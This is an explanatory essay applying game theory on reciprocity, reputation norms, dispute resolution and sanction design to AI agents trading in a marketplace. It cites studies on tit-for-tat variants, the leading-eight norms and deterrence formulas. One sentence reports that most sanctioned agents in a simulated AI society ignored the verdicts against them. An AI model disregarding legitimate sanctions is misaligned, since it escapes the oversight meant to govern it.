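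This is harder to manage when an agent deals with many others at once and its treatment of one partner affects how it treats the next. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* finds that without this spillover, tit for tat with no forgiveness holds up best against a single agent that always defects. As spillover increases, the most robust level of generosity rises and then falls.

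Instructions can make language models somewhat more forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, GPT-4, now an old model, resumed cooperating after a defection when told that other players sometimes make mistakes. The same information makes people more forgiving. But it doesn't specify how many defections to forgive, and a model that excuses every defection as a mistake is easy to exploit.

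### Win-stay, lose-shift

Under another strategy, win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov), a player doesn't consider who was to blame. It repeats its last move if that move did well and changes it if it did badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating only if both players made the same move in the previous round. If B defects by mistake, their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both cooperate again.

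The recovery is quick, but A bears the whole loss. B earns 5 and then 1, the same total of 6 it would have earned by cooperating, while A earns 0 and then 1. B loses nothing by the slip, so it has no reason to avoid defecting deliberately. Boerlijst and colleagues show that win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if *T* + *wP* is less than *R* + *wR*. With the payoffs used here, *w* would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability.

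It also does badly against a constant defector, because it tries cooperating again after every round of mutual defection. It averages 0.5 a round while the defector averages 3, as much as a cooperative partner would get. It also exploits players who always cooperate. If it defects against one by accident, it gets a higher payoff and keeps defecting. An agent trained to repeat whatever worked last time could learn the same behaviour without anyone intending it.

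A more cautious variant, prudent Pavlov, returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. That makes it stable here if *w* is above about 0.62. The table compares it with the others, and the second column gives the total loss after one slip for a pair using the same rule.

| Rule | Loss to the pair after one slip | Average per round against a constant defector | What the defector averages | Recovers from a perception error? |
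|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 per round, without end | 1 | 1 | No |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Generous tit for tat | 3 on average | 0.67 | 2.33 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5 | 0.5 | 3 | Yes |
| Prudent Pavlov | 9 | 0.67 | 2.33 | Yes |

Contrite tit for tat loses the least when recovering from a slip that both players see, and it gives a constant defector nothing after the first round. The last column shows its weakness, which is that contrition depends on the two players agreeing about who is in bad standing.

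The table also assumes that both agents use the same rule, but agents from different developers may not. Suppose A uses contrite tit for tat, B uses win-stay, lose-shift, and B defects by mistake. Both defect in the next round, then A defects while B cooperates. A now treats the matter as settled and cooperates, but B defects because their last moves differed, and the sequence starts again. Each rule corrects errors when both agents use it, but by Boerlijst and colleagues' formula the mixed pair averages only about 2.33 each over the long run.

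*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) found in tournaments and simulations that generosity was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to errors, and that contrition was more effective when they had. So a developer that knows nothing about the agents its own agent will meet has some reason to choose generosity. Contrition is a better option for a marketplace that can require every seller to use the same record of standing.

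### What onlookers should think of the punisher

So far, only the two parties have had to agree that a response was justified. In a marketplace with thousands of sellers, A may rarely meet B again, so B's incentive to be honest comes from how everyone else will treat it. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. The standard model is a donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* to provide a recipient with a larger benefit *b*. Partners change every round, and everyone knows whether each player's reputation is good or bad.

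Under image scoring, the simplest way to assign reputations, a donor gets a good reputation for helping and a bad one for refusing, regardless of who the recipient is. Suppose B has a bad reputation and A refuses to help it. A then gets a bad reputation too, so C refuses to help A and also gets a bad reputation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) attributes this chain of refusals to image scoring's inability to distinguish a refusal that punishes from one that exploits.

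Self-interest doesn't repair this. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, show that helping is the best choice when

(chance of a good reputation after helping − chance after refusing) × value of a good reputation > *c*.

Under image scoring, refusing to help harms an agent's reputation equally whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad. If protecting its reputation is reason enough for an agent to help a good recipient, it is also reason enough to help a bad one. Suppose helping uses 1 unit of agent A's resources and a good reputation is worth 5 units. If A refuses to help agent B, which has a bad reputation, A saves 1 unit but loses 5, so A helps B anyway. But if every agent does this, a bad reputation has no consequences and no agent has a reason to earn a good one. The threat of refusal can deter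 wrongdoers only if agents can refuse them without losing their own good reputations.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for norms that solve the problem. A norm in their framework specifies how to judge each of two actions for every combination of the donor's and recipient's reputations (eight judgments) and what a donor should do in each of the four combinations. That gives 2¹², or 4,096, possible norms. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) recounts that only eight of them were stable and produced high levels of cooperation. These "leading eight" norms agree on five of the eight judgments.

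| Donor | Recipient | If the donor helps | If the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Norms differ | Good |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Bad | Norms differ | Norms differ |

Each of the three open cells can take either of two values, which gives the eight norms. All eight let a good donor refuse to help a bad recipient and remain good, and let a bad donor become good again by helping a good recipient.

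If we fill the open cells with "good" for helping and "bad" for refusing, we get the table for contrite tit for tat again. So the rule that stops two players from feuding is also one of the few that can stop a feud from spreading through a population. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, simulated agents that learned from experience could sustain all eight norms if they gave the next round a weight of more than *c*/*b* relative to the present one. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, the weight only needs to exceed 0.2.

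*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) contrasts a forgiving norm, under which anything a donor does to a bad recipient counts as good, with a strict one called stern judging, under which helping a bad recipient is itself bad. On a marketplace with stern judging, a seller that kept trading with B after B locked out A would lose its own reputation. This makes a boycott hard to evade, but it also makes offenders of sellers that only wanted to stay out of the quarrel.

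The rule for cases where both parties are bad can create a loophole. Under four of the leading eight, including both of the norms just described, a bad donor becomes good by refusing to help a bad recipient, so constant defectors can gain good reputations by refusing to help each other. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated populations in which a third of the players never helped anyone. Players following these four norms regarded between 31% and 50% of the constant defectors as good, depending on the norm. Contrite tit for tat avoids this because it treats a defection as justified only when the defector is in good standing, and that rule seems safer for agents.

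Refusing to help is a mild response. Glynatsi and colleagues also consider a harsher one, in which the donor accepts a loss to make the recipient worse off. An agent will choose this over refusal only if it gains enough extra reputation to make up for the loss. If onlookers think no better of a seller that attacks a wrongdoer than of one that stops trading with it, no self-interested seller will attack. A community can therefore keep its responses mild by giving no extra credit for harsh ones.

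Glynatsi and colleagues find that public reputations can tolerate a fair number of errors. Suppose 5% of attempts to help fail, 5% of refusals are mistaken for help, and 5% of reputations are reversed. By their formula, stern judging is stable if the benefit of help is at least about 1.23 times its cost. This holds only while everyone sees the same reputations, errors included. Most of the leading eight norms break down when observers keep private opinions. Evidence is also mixed on whether people regard punishment as justified when it is justified under these norms, so agents that learned their moral judgments from people may not follow the norms unless a designer spells them out.

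### Wireless relays that mishear each other

Engineers have already used contrite tit for tat to limit retaliation among machines. Some wireless networks have no central tower, so devices pass on each other's data packets. Forwarding uses battery, so a selfish device may send its own packets but drop everyone else's. To guard against this, relay A can hand a packet to relay B and then listen for B to transmit it. If B seems to drop too many packets, A starts dropping B's.

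Sometimes another device transmits while B is forwarding a packet. The signals collide, so A cannot decode B's transmission and wrongly records the packet as dropped. A retaliates, B detects this and retaliates in turn, and two cooperative relays stop carrying each other's traffic.

One remedy is a generous rule that overlooks some fraction of apparent drops, but the right fraction is hard to choose. Suppose collisions hide 10% of the packets that B forwards. If A overlooks only 5%, it will punish an honest neighbour, and if it overlooks 15%, a selfish neighbour can drop more than 5% of A's packets without being punished. Jaramillo and Srikant showed that two generous relays reach full cooperation only if the allowance exactly equals the rate at which collisions hide forwarded packets. Real relays can only estimate that rate, which changes as devices move.

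Jaramillo and Srikant therefore designed a scheme called DARWIN, which takes its main idea from contrite tit for tat and doesn't need a perfect estimate. A relay that appears to have dropped too many packets doesn't treat some dropping in return as a new offence, so a misheard packet no longer starts a cycle of retaliation.

A collision causes a perception error, which ordinary contrite tit for tat cannot handle. B did forward the packet, so it would consider its own standing good and A's response unprovoked. For contrition to work, B has to find out what A heard, so the relays must share their counts. B can then make amends for something it didn't do, with the loss of a few packets. But sharing counts would also let a dishonest relay report drops that never happened and save its battery while its neighbour made amends.

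## What should agents do when they disagree about who did wrong?

Wireless relays can share their packet counts to settle which of them should make amends. Other agents may find it harder to agree because they saw different things or have different views of what the rules allow.

### When both sellers think they are in the right

Suppose both sellers use contrite tit for tat. In round 2 both cooperate, but a marketplace fault locks A out of its account, and A concludes that B did it.

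| Round | A | B | Standing afterwards, as A sees it | Standing afterwards, as B sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | Both good | Both good |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates, but A sees a defection | A good, B bad | Both good |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | Both good | A bad, B good |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | A good, B bad | Both good |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | Both good | A bad, B good |

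Both sellers apply the rule correctly throughout. A defects in round 3 to punish B. B knows it did nothing wrong in round 2, so it considers A's move unprovoked and punishes A in round 4. A considers this a second unprovoked attack. Herrera and Kydd, who trace the same sequence, point out that each player always believes it is in good standing. The sellers take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players do after an accident.

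Both sellers end up defecting permanently if A also misreads B's cooperation in round 3. A then defects again in round 4 because it thinks B still owes amends, and B defects in the same round to punish A for round 3. Each now believes the other must cooperate to regain good standing, but neither does, so both keep defecting. If the sellers misread each other in the same round, perhaps because the fault locked them both out, they reach this state immediately.

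### Disputes over facts and disputes over rules

Some disputes are about what happened. In one of Herrera and Kydd's examples, rebels launch a large attack and the government they are fighting infers that a neighbouring state helped them, but the neighbour knows that it didn't.

Other disputes continue even when everyone agrees on the facts. The sequence of events that led to the First World War is not in serious doubt, but the Allies held that Germany started the war by invading Belgium, while Germany held that Russia had started it by mobilising. Similarly, if A reserves all of B's lamps each morning and cancels the reservations each evening, both sellers can see this in the order history and still disagree about whether A broke a rule.

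A small difference in how the parties classify an act can matter more than a large difference in its effects. Herrera and Kydd imagine a treaty that limits each side to 1,000 warheads. Going from 990 to 1,000 would probably bother nobody, but going from 1,000 to 1,010 would violate the treaty, even though the military effect is almost the same.

The parties may also have reasons not to agree. The Allies used Germany's guilt to justify reparations, so Germany could weaken the case for paying by disputing its guilt. A seller has a similar reason to deny tampering if it would owe compensation after admitting it.

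### Three rules that need no apology

Herrera and Kydd looked for strategies that can end a dispute while each side still blames the other. They focused on generous tit for tat and three others:

- **Tit for Two Tats** defects only if the other player seems to have defected in both of the last two rounds.
- **Cooperate After Mutual Punishment (CAMP)** defects only if the other player alone seems to have defected in the last round. If both defected, it cooperates.
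- **Don't Look Back in Anger (DLBA)** also defects if the other player alone seems to have defected in the last round, unless DLBA was the only defector in the round before that. If its retaliation leads to a round of mutual defection, it defects once more. After two rounds of mutual defection, it cooperates.

If both sellers use the same rule, the lockout dispute continues as follows. C means cooperate, D means defect, and A's move comes first.

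| Round | Contrite tit for tat | Tit for Two Tats | CAMP | DLBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (A misreads B) | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 3 | D, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, D |
| 5 | D, C | C, C | D, C | C, C |
| 6 | C, D | C, C | C, D | C, C |

With Tit for Two Tats, A ignores a single apparent offence, so neither seller retaliates. With DLBA, each seller retaliates once. A then notices that it gained at B's expense in round 3 and lost in round 4, treats the two as cancelling out, and cooperates, though B may still believe that A started it.

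CAMP does not end this dispute by itself, but an accidental defection can end it. If one seller tries to cooperate and defects by accident, both will have defected in the same round, and both then cooperate. The same accident would leave two tit-for-tat players defecting permanently. If both sellers misread each other in round 2, they defect together once under CAMP and then cooperate. DLBA takes two rounds of mutual defection to recover, and contrite tit for tat never recovers.

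### How the rules did in a tournament

Herrera and Kydd ran a tournament with nine strategies. Besides the three above, they included contrite tit for tat, a generous tit for tat that forgave 5% of defections, and a strategy that never forgives. The other three were exploiters. One always defected, one alternated between cooperating and defecting, and one played tit for tat but sometimes defected at random.

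Each pair played 50 games of 200 rounds. In each round, both players scored 5 if they cooperated and 2 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 6 and the other player scored 1. Successful strategies then became more common over 1,000 generations. Herrera and Kydd varied the rates of accidental defection and of mistaking cooperation for defection from 0% to 15% each, giving 256 combinations.

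DLBA finished as the most common strategy in 230 of them. Tit for Two Tats won 24, mostly where accidental defections were rare, and CAMP won two. The scores below are averages per round with both error rates at 10%.

| Strategy | Score against itself | Score against a constant defector | What the constant defector scores | What the alternator scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.17 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 3.07 |
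| Generous tit for tat | 2.52 | 1.95 | 2.20 | 3.02 |
| Tit for Two Tats | 3.53 | 1.99 | 2.03 | 4.28 |
| CAMP | 3.46 | 1.52 | 3.72 | 3.36 |
| DLBA | 3.89 | 1.67 | 3.18 | 3.82 |

Two contrite players did barely better than if they had defected in every round. DLBA did best against itself. Neither exploiter scored more against DLBA than DLBA scored against itself, which is true of no other strategy in the table. An agent can also benefit from using DLBA before anyone else does. Against a contrite player, DLBA averaged 3.55, while another contrite player would have averaged 2.17.

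### What forgiving an exploiter costs

A constant defector never apologises, so a strategy that forgives without an apology keeps giving it new chances. At these error rates, a player facing a constant defector loses 0.32 per round by using DLBA instead of contrite tit for tat, and the defector gains 1.15.

The alternator is a greater danger, though how great depends on the payoffs. Without errors, DLBA and the alternator settle into a four-round cycle. The alternator gets the mutual-cooperation payoff once, the payoff for exploiting twice, and the victim's payoff once, when DLBA retaliates. With Herrera and Kydd's payoffs this averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by cooperating. With the sellers' payoffs from earlier sections it averages 3.25, more than the 3 for cooperating. Alternating is less profitable than cooperating only if three times the mutual-cooperation payoff exceeds twice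 the payoff for exploiting plus the victim's payoff. Herrera and Kydd acknowledge that their payoffs favour strategies that can return to cooperation, so a marketplace should check its own payoffs before adopting DLBA.

The alternator does even better against Tit for Two Tats, which never retaliates against it. With the sellers' payoffs, the alternator would average 4. CAMP is instead weak against a constant defector, because it cooperates with one every other round. The defector would average 3, the same as an honest partner, so it would have no reason to stop defecting.

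A seller could limit these losses by counting its disputes with each partner. If two honest DLBA players each misread 1% of cooperative moves, a dispute starts about once every 50 rounds, while the alternator forces DLBA to forgive it once every four rounds. The seller can stop forgiving a partner when the two have had far more disputes than error would explain, without deciding who was to blame for any of them.

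### An example from diplomacy

Herrera and Kydd see something like DLBA in American policy towards China after June 1989. That month, the Chinese army killed hundreds of people, or thousands by some estimates, while clearing protesters from Tiananmen Square. Chinese leaders described the protests as a Western plot to overthrow them. The United States saw an unprovoked attack on a peaceful movement for democracy, and suspended arms sales, aid and loans.

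Several of the sanctions were supposed to last until China met conditions that included human rights standards. China conceded nothing, but in 1994 President Clinton stopped linking its trade status to its human rights record, and cooperation resumed. The two governments still disagree about what happened.

This shows that countries can end a punishment without agreeing on blame. It is weaker evidence that they should, since the sanctions did not bring about the reforms they were meant to encourage. Herrera and Kydd leave open whether cooperation is shallower when nobody has admitted fault. They note that Germany acknowledged its responsibility for the Second World War more fully than Japan did and now has much closer relations with its neighbours. But France and West Germany had greatly improved their relations by the late 1950s, before West Germany began to examine its crimes thoroughly.

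### When agents disagree about what is fair

There are often several ways to cooperate, and each party prefers a different one, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way. Suppose A and B share a delivery van that can run in the morning or in the evening. If they ask for different times, the van doesn't run.

| | B asks for morning | B asks for evening |
|---|---|---|
| **A asks for morning** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
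| **A asks for evening** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The morning run gives the higher total, and the evening run is better for whoever gets less. Tossing a coin each day gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another standard measure of a fair bargain. All three choices are defensible, but if A insists on the highest total and B insists on equality, each will think the other is refusing to cooperate, and neither will get anything.

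*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) used four games to test what happens when separately trained agents meet. In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, the agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they shared an idea of fairness and much worse if they didn't.

Some of these agents used a version of tit for tat for complex environments. Each learned a cooperative policy that maximised some measure of fairness, and a punishment policy that it switched to when it detected a defection. In one bargaining game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. They earned the highest total by always collecting the coins that required both of them, but this favoured one player. An agent whose measure penalised inequality would therefore expect the other player to sometimes take a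 coin for itself. An agent whose measure counted only the total classified some of these moves as defections and punished them.

Stastny and colleagues scored each pair of agents on a scale where 0 meant cooperation had failed and 1 was the best possible result under at least one of the two principles. Two agents that maximised their total payoff scored 0.82. When one of them was paired with an inequality-averse agent, the score fell to 0.12. With the roles reversed, the same pairing scored 0.92, presumably because the game now favoured the agent that was willing to share.

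One remedy is to give an agent a list of acceptable principles instead of one. If its partner does something unexpected, this flexible agent checks whether the behaviour fits another principle on the list. If it does, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the principles. Replacing the inequality-averse agent in one pair with a flexible agent raised the pair's score from 0.12 to 0.69. Two flexible agents scored 0.91.

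However, a flexible agent is easy to take advantage of. If B accepts either run and A accepts only mornings, the van will run every morning and B will get 1 instead of 2. Owners may therefore prefer stubborn agents, but two stubborn agents get nothing. Stastny and colleagues prove that some version of this trade-off is unavoidable. For example, if each agent's policy is stable when both follow that agent's principle, A can get at most 2 when the principles clash. If A could get more by insisting on mornings, it would also have a reason to break an evening arrangement, so that arrangement would not be stable.

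The agents in these experiments also knew each other's payoffs exactly. Real agents may not, and an owner can gain by misrepresenting them.

Stastny and colleagues suggested that future agents might discuss which principle to use. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) tries something close to this with language models. It gives agents opposing ethical frameworks from philosophical texts and has them deliberate over how to allocate resources when no allocation can satisfy all the frameworks.

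Other recent work suggests that language models may instead agree too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while people made concessions to be fair. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) found that agents reached agreement easily across 160 negotiation tasks, but only 8.5% of Claude's agreements and 8.1% of GPT-5.4's were both efficient and fair. An agent's acceptance of an offer is therefore poor evidence that the terms were fair to its owner.

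### When onlookers form their own opinions

Disagreement can also spread to agents that had no part in the original dispute. The leading eight norms for judging reputations work well if everyone shares the same opinions. Suppose instead that each seller forms its own opinions of the others. A wrongly believes that C is bad and refuses to help it. D knows that C is good, so it judges A to be bad and refuses to help A. E also wrongly believes that C is bad, so it still thinks A is good and judges D to be bad for refusing to help A. The mistake about C has now damaged the reputations of A and D, even though all the sellers apply the same norm.

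Hilbe and colleagues simulated this in populations of 50, in which players misread 5% of the actions they observed. Players following each norm competed with players who always helped and players who never did. Five of the eight norms sustained almost no cooperation. Followers of the norm that matches contrite tit for tat averaged about 30% of the population, and players who never helped averaged 66%. The most successful norm differs in that its followers condemn good players who help bad ones. They averaged 89% of the population, but the cooperation rate still rarely went above 65%.

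Disagreement causes the trouble, not missing information. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) shows that failing to observe some actions does no harm if everyone shares the same opinions. If observers see only half of a seller's actions, each observation affects the seller's reputation for twice as long, so the two effects cancel.

*Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) explains why agreement matters. Suppose Alice must decide whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. She cares about Charlie's opinion of Bob, because Charlie will judge her by it. If people form their opinions independently, she cannot infer Charlie's opinion of Bob from her own. She then gains nothing by treating good and bad people differently, and does best either to help everyone or to help no one. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative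 norm is evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent.

Partial agreement may be enough to keep a norm stable. Suppose agents follow the strict norm of stern judging, recipients of help gain five times what helpers give up, and observers misjudge 2% of the time. By Murase and Hilbe's formulas, the norm becomes stable once an agent that thinks well of a seller can expect about 60% of others to agree. If agents form their opinions independently, it can expect only 50%. But even at 60% agreement, agents help each other only about 56% of the time, compared with 98% when everyone agrees.

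Researchers have tried several repairs:

- **Forgiveness.** *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* tests whether occasional leniency helps. It works well between two players, but it does not rescue the leading eight.
- **Graded reputations.** The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation* describes a more promising approach, in which players keep a score for each other instead of a verdict of good or bad. One misjudged act then need not ruin a reputation.
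- **Shared opinions.** In Murase and Hilbe's model, gossip or a public institution can bring opinions close enough together to make cooperation stable. They warn that this may itself be costly, and that it becomes harder as a group grows.

### A common standard, a shared record or a truce

A shared record is the obvious remedy for disputes over facts. If the marketplace had logged who changed each account, A could have found out that a fault had locked it out. Agents can keep such logs much more easily than governments can investigate each other.

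Agents can see the same events and still judge them differently. In one of Murase and Hilbe's simulations, all 100 players watched every interaction and judged by the same rule, stern judging. Each independently made mistakes in 2% of its judgements, and two players ended up agreeing no more often than by chance. A marketplace should therefore record each seller's current standing as well as the events, so that agents don't have to work it out separately. Someone, ideally a neutral judge, has to decide that standing. An agent may still ignore the verdict, as most sanctioned agents did in the simulated society of AI agents studied in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026).

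Agents that disagree about the rules need a common standard. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), all agents have the same responsibility to report violations, and a separate model compares the accused agent's recent actions with a written list of norms. The model is told to ignore unstated norms and can answer that it is uncertain. An uncertain answer can show where the list needs clarification, which a forced verdict would hide.

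Without a written standard, each agent would rely on its own sense of what deserves punishment, which seems unwise with current models. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models predict angrier and less tolerant reactions to violations than people actually have. The models it tested could often tell right from wrong but had trouble judging who may respond and how strongly. A written standard should therefore specify who may respond to an offence and how strongly, as well as what counts as an offence.

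In a truce, agents agree to stop punishing each other without agreeing on who was to blame. This is useful when the record is incomplete or the standard is unclear, and an agent can begin a truce alone by following a rule like DLBA. However, a real victim may get no compensation, and the same dispute can recur because nobody has settled what the rule is.

For these reasons, a truce seems best as a fallback. If A complains about a lockout, the marketplace can check its log to see whether B caused it and its rules to see whether B was allowed to. If that doesn't settle the matter, both sellers can stop retaliating and go back to trading. The marketplace can then clarify the rule for future cases and watch for sellers that keep ending up in disputes nobody can resolve.

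## How severe should a sanction be, and when should it end?

After a marketplace identifies who broke which rule, it still has to choose a penalty. A penalty that is too small leaves rule-breaking profitable, while one that is too large can ruin an honest seller over a single error and give it a good reason to fight back.

### Four measures of severity

Suppose A secretly disables B's account during the busiest hour. A gains 10, B loses 15, and the marketplace identifies the culprit in one in four such lockouts. The marketplace could base the sanction on any of four things.

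| Measure | Sanction for A | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain | 10 | A still profits from the lockouts that nobody traces |
| B's loss | 15 | The same, and some losses have no price |
| What it takes to deter A | More than 40 | Far larger than the harm, and just as large for a seller convicted by mistake |
| What A deserves | No exact figure | People disagree about it, and it may not apply to software |

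Restitution is based on what the offending agent gained, and compensation on what the victim lost. Both are easy to justify because they only undo part of what happened. But if an agent only has to hand back its gain when caught, it is never worse off for trying, so any chance of not being caught makes the attempt worthwhile.

The traditional view of desert holds that a penalty should match the seriousness of the wrong, which depends on the harm and on how far the offender was to blame. This explains why a deliberate lockout seems to deserve a heavier penalty than a careless script with the same effect. But desert is better at ranking offences than at setting the size of each penalty, since nothing about a lockout makes 20 the right penalty rather than 30. Many people would also deny that software can deserve anything. A's owner can deserve a penalty, but may not have known about the lockout.

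The ranking is still useful for deterrence. If slowing down a rival's shop carries the same penalty as deleting its data, an agent that has already slowed the shop risks no extra penalty by deleting the data too.

### Deterring an offence that often goes undetected

Let *G* be what A gains from a violation, *p* the chance that the marketplace catches it, and *S* the sanction. On average A makes *G* − *pS*, so the violation doesn't pay if

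*p* × *S* > *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a detection rate of one in four, the sanction must exceed 40. If the marketplace first makes A return the 10, the additional fine must exceed 30.

Economists often base a fine on the harm instead of the gain. Polinsky and Shavell, for example, conclude that the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, plus the cost of imposing the fine. If a lockout does 15 in harm, the chance of detection is one in four, and each fine costs the marketplace 2 to process, the fine is 15 × 4 + 2, or 62. A then pays an average of 15.50 per lockout, of which 15 covers the harm and 0.50 the processing.

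A fine based on the victim's loss works like a price. If A could gain 100 by locking B out of its account on the busiest day of the year, and B still lost only 15, A would do it and pay the fine. That may be acceptable for pollution, since some factories are worth having despite their smoke. But such a fine protects a seller's account poorly, because the marketplace presumably wants others to leave the account alone however much they would gain. For these violations, the sanction should be based on the offender's gain.

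Only the product of *p* and *S* matters in the deterrence condition, so a fine of 400 with a detection rate of one in forty would deter A as well as a fine of 40 with a rate of one in four. The first policy saves money on monitoring, and a larger fine costs almost nothing to announce. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics' *law, public enforcement of* (2008) explains why the burden of the extra risk can outweigh these savings when people dislike risk. Such people fear a small chance of a huge fine more than its average cost, so a fine below 400 would deter them equally well. The marketplace therefore collects less in fines on average, and this shortfall reflects the burden of the extra risk.

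The owner of a software agent may be averse to risk even if the agent isn't. The owner also has a limited amount to lose. If A's account holds 30 and the marketplace can't reach anything else, a fine of 400 has the same effect as a fine of 30, and the marketplace has to catch more than a third of lockouts to deter A.

### What severe penalties do to innocent agents

Now suppose that in each period the marketplace also mistakenly sanctions 5% of the sellers that broke no rule. With a sanction of 40, each innocent seller loses an average of 2 per period. If it makes 20 per period, that is a tenth of its profit.

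These errors also weaken deterrence, because a seller who obeys the rules can still be sanctioned. An honest seller loses 5% of *S* on average and an offender loses 25%, so offending adds only 20% of *S* to the expected loss. The sanction therefore has to exceed 50, not 40, to deter the offence, which raises the honest seller's expected loss to 2.50.

If few sellers offend, most of those sanctioned will be innocent. Suppose 4 out of 100 sellers disable a rival's account in some period. The marketplace catches one of them on average and wrongly sanctions about five others. If the threat deterred everyone, every sanction would be a mistake.

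An innocent seller that has to pay 50 has a real grievance, and if it retaliates when wronged, the sanction may start the kind of conflict it was supposed to prevent. A guilty seller can complain too. It pays several times the harm it did only because other lockouts went unsolved, and it may have had no part in those.

Better detection eases all of these problems. If access logs let the marketplace trace nine in ten lockouts, a sanction of 12 is enough to deter A, even with the same 5% error rate. Because 12 is less than B's loss, requiring A to compensate B would be a sufficient deterrent. An innocent seller would expect to lose only 0.60 per period. Proportionality and deterrence therefore conflict mainly where detection is poor. Governments may have to accept that conflict for some crimes, but a platform that can record every login has less need for rare and severe penalties.

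### The shortest punishment that works

Two agents with no marketplace overseeing them can't fine each other, but either can punish the other by not cooperating for a while. The severity of the punishment then depends on how long it lasts.

With the sellers' usual payoffs, A gains 2 by defecting once against a cooperator (5 instead of 3). It then loses 2 in each round of mutual defection (1 instead of 3), but it values later payoffs less. Suppose its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that a payoff in the next round is worth 90% as much to it as the same payoff now. (The chance of meeting again, *w*, had the same role in earlier calculations.) The loss from one round of mutual defection is then worth 2 × 0.9, or 1.8, which is less than the gain. A second round adds a loss of 2 × 0.81, or 1.62, bringing the total to 3.42. This exceeds the gain, so two rounds are enough.

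Writing δ for the discount factor, *n* rounds of mutual defection deter a single defection if

(*R* − *P*)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) > *T* − *R*,

where *T*, *R* and *P* are again the payoffs from exploiting a cooperator, from mutual cooperation and from mutual defection.

If a player responds to one defection by never cooperating again, a strategy known as grim trigger, A loses 18, which is nine times its gain, and the victim also loses 18. The sixteen or so units beyond what deterrence requires have no effect on an agent that already finds defection unprofitable. After an accidental defection they serve no purpose either, because there was no decision to deter.

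Punishing by mutual defection hurts the victim as well as the offender. *It's Payback Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2022) describes a "Payback" strategy that avoids this by having the offender cooperate for one round while the victim defects. Payback makes the same moves as contrite tit for tat, but it is defined by three states (cooperating, punishing and repaying) rather than by a record of each player's standing.

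| Response to one defection | Cost to the offender at δ = 0.9 | Effect on the victim | Deters if δ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of mutual defection | 1.8 | Loses 1.8 | Never enough |
| Two rounds of mutual defection | 3.42 | Loses 3.42 | 0.62 |
| Permanent mutual defection | 18 | Loses 18 | 0.50 |
| One round of Payback | 2.7 | Gains 1.8 | 0.67 |

Permanent punishment has an advantage over two rounds of punishment only when the future matters little to the agents. With a discount factor between 0.50 and 0.62, only permanent punishment deters. Above that range, making punishment permanent adds losses without improving deterrence.

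In the 1980s the economist Dilip Abreu studied how harsh a punishment can be while remaining credible. Abreu's "optimal penal codes" assign each player the worst sequence of play that the player would still go along with, and restart the sequence if the player refuses. The same sequence follows any deviation by that player, however small. These codes show whether cooperation is possible at all, because if the harshest credible threat can't sustain it, no milder one can. But they suit settings where players see each other's moves perfectly and never make mistakes, so that nobody has to carry out the threat and its severity does no harm. Agents that do make mistakes will bring these punishments on themselves and suffer their full severity.

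Bigoni and colleagues calculated how much this matters, using the design of an earlier experiment in which a computer randomly reversed some of the players' moves. When the benefit of cooperation was four times its cost and there were no errors, pairs using Payback, tit for tat or grim trigger could expect to earn 48. With one move in eight reversed, expected earnings fell to 38.8 for Payback, 30.6 for tit for tat and 19.6 for grim trigger.

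Some evidence suggests that people punish this way. Bigoni and colleagues reanalysed the experiment's data and classified 7% to 15% of the participants in the versions with errors as Payback players, including some whom the original analysis had counted as using tit for tat. Most participants fitted other strategies better, and many did not punish a first defection. Bigoni and colleagues also point to evidence that price-fixing cartels punish members asymmetrically, so the method can sustain arrangements that are bad for everyone outside them.

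### Paying off a debt

*Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory* recommends something close to a punishment that compensates the victim. In the essay, if Bob defects while Alice cooperates, he owes her a debt. Alice may treat him less favourably until he has settled it, and the penalty for treating her unfairly is limited. She can also enforce a debt that Bob owes to Carol, which makes it harder for him to avoid it by dealing with someone else. The essay gives governments the job of making it common knowledge which acts create a debt, how large it is and how they will enforce it.

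Unlike a feud, a debt ends once it is repaid, but the parties have to agree on its size. When A defects against B, B gets 0 instead of 3. If A repays by letting B defect in the next round, A gives up 3 but B gains only 2. A direct payment of 3 would cost A the same and fully compensate B. Agents that can transfer money should therefore usually settle that way, and withdraw cooperation only from partners that won't pay.

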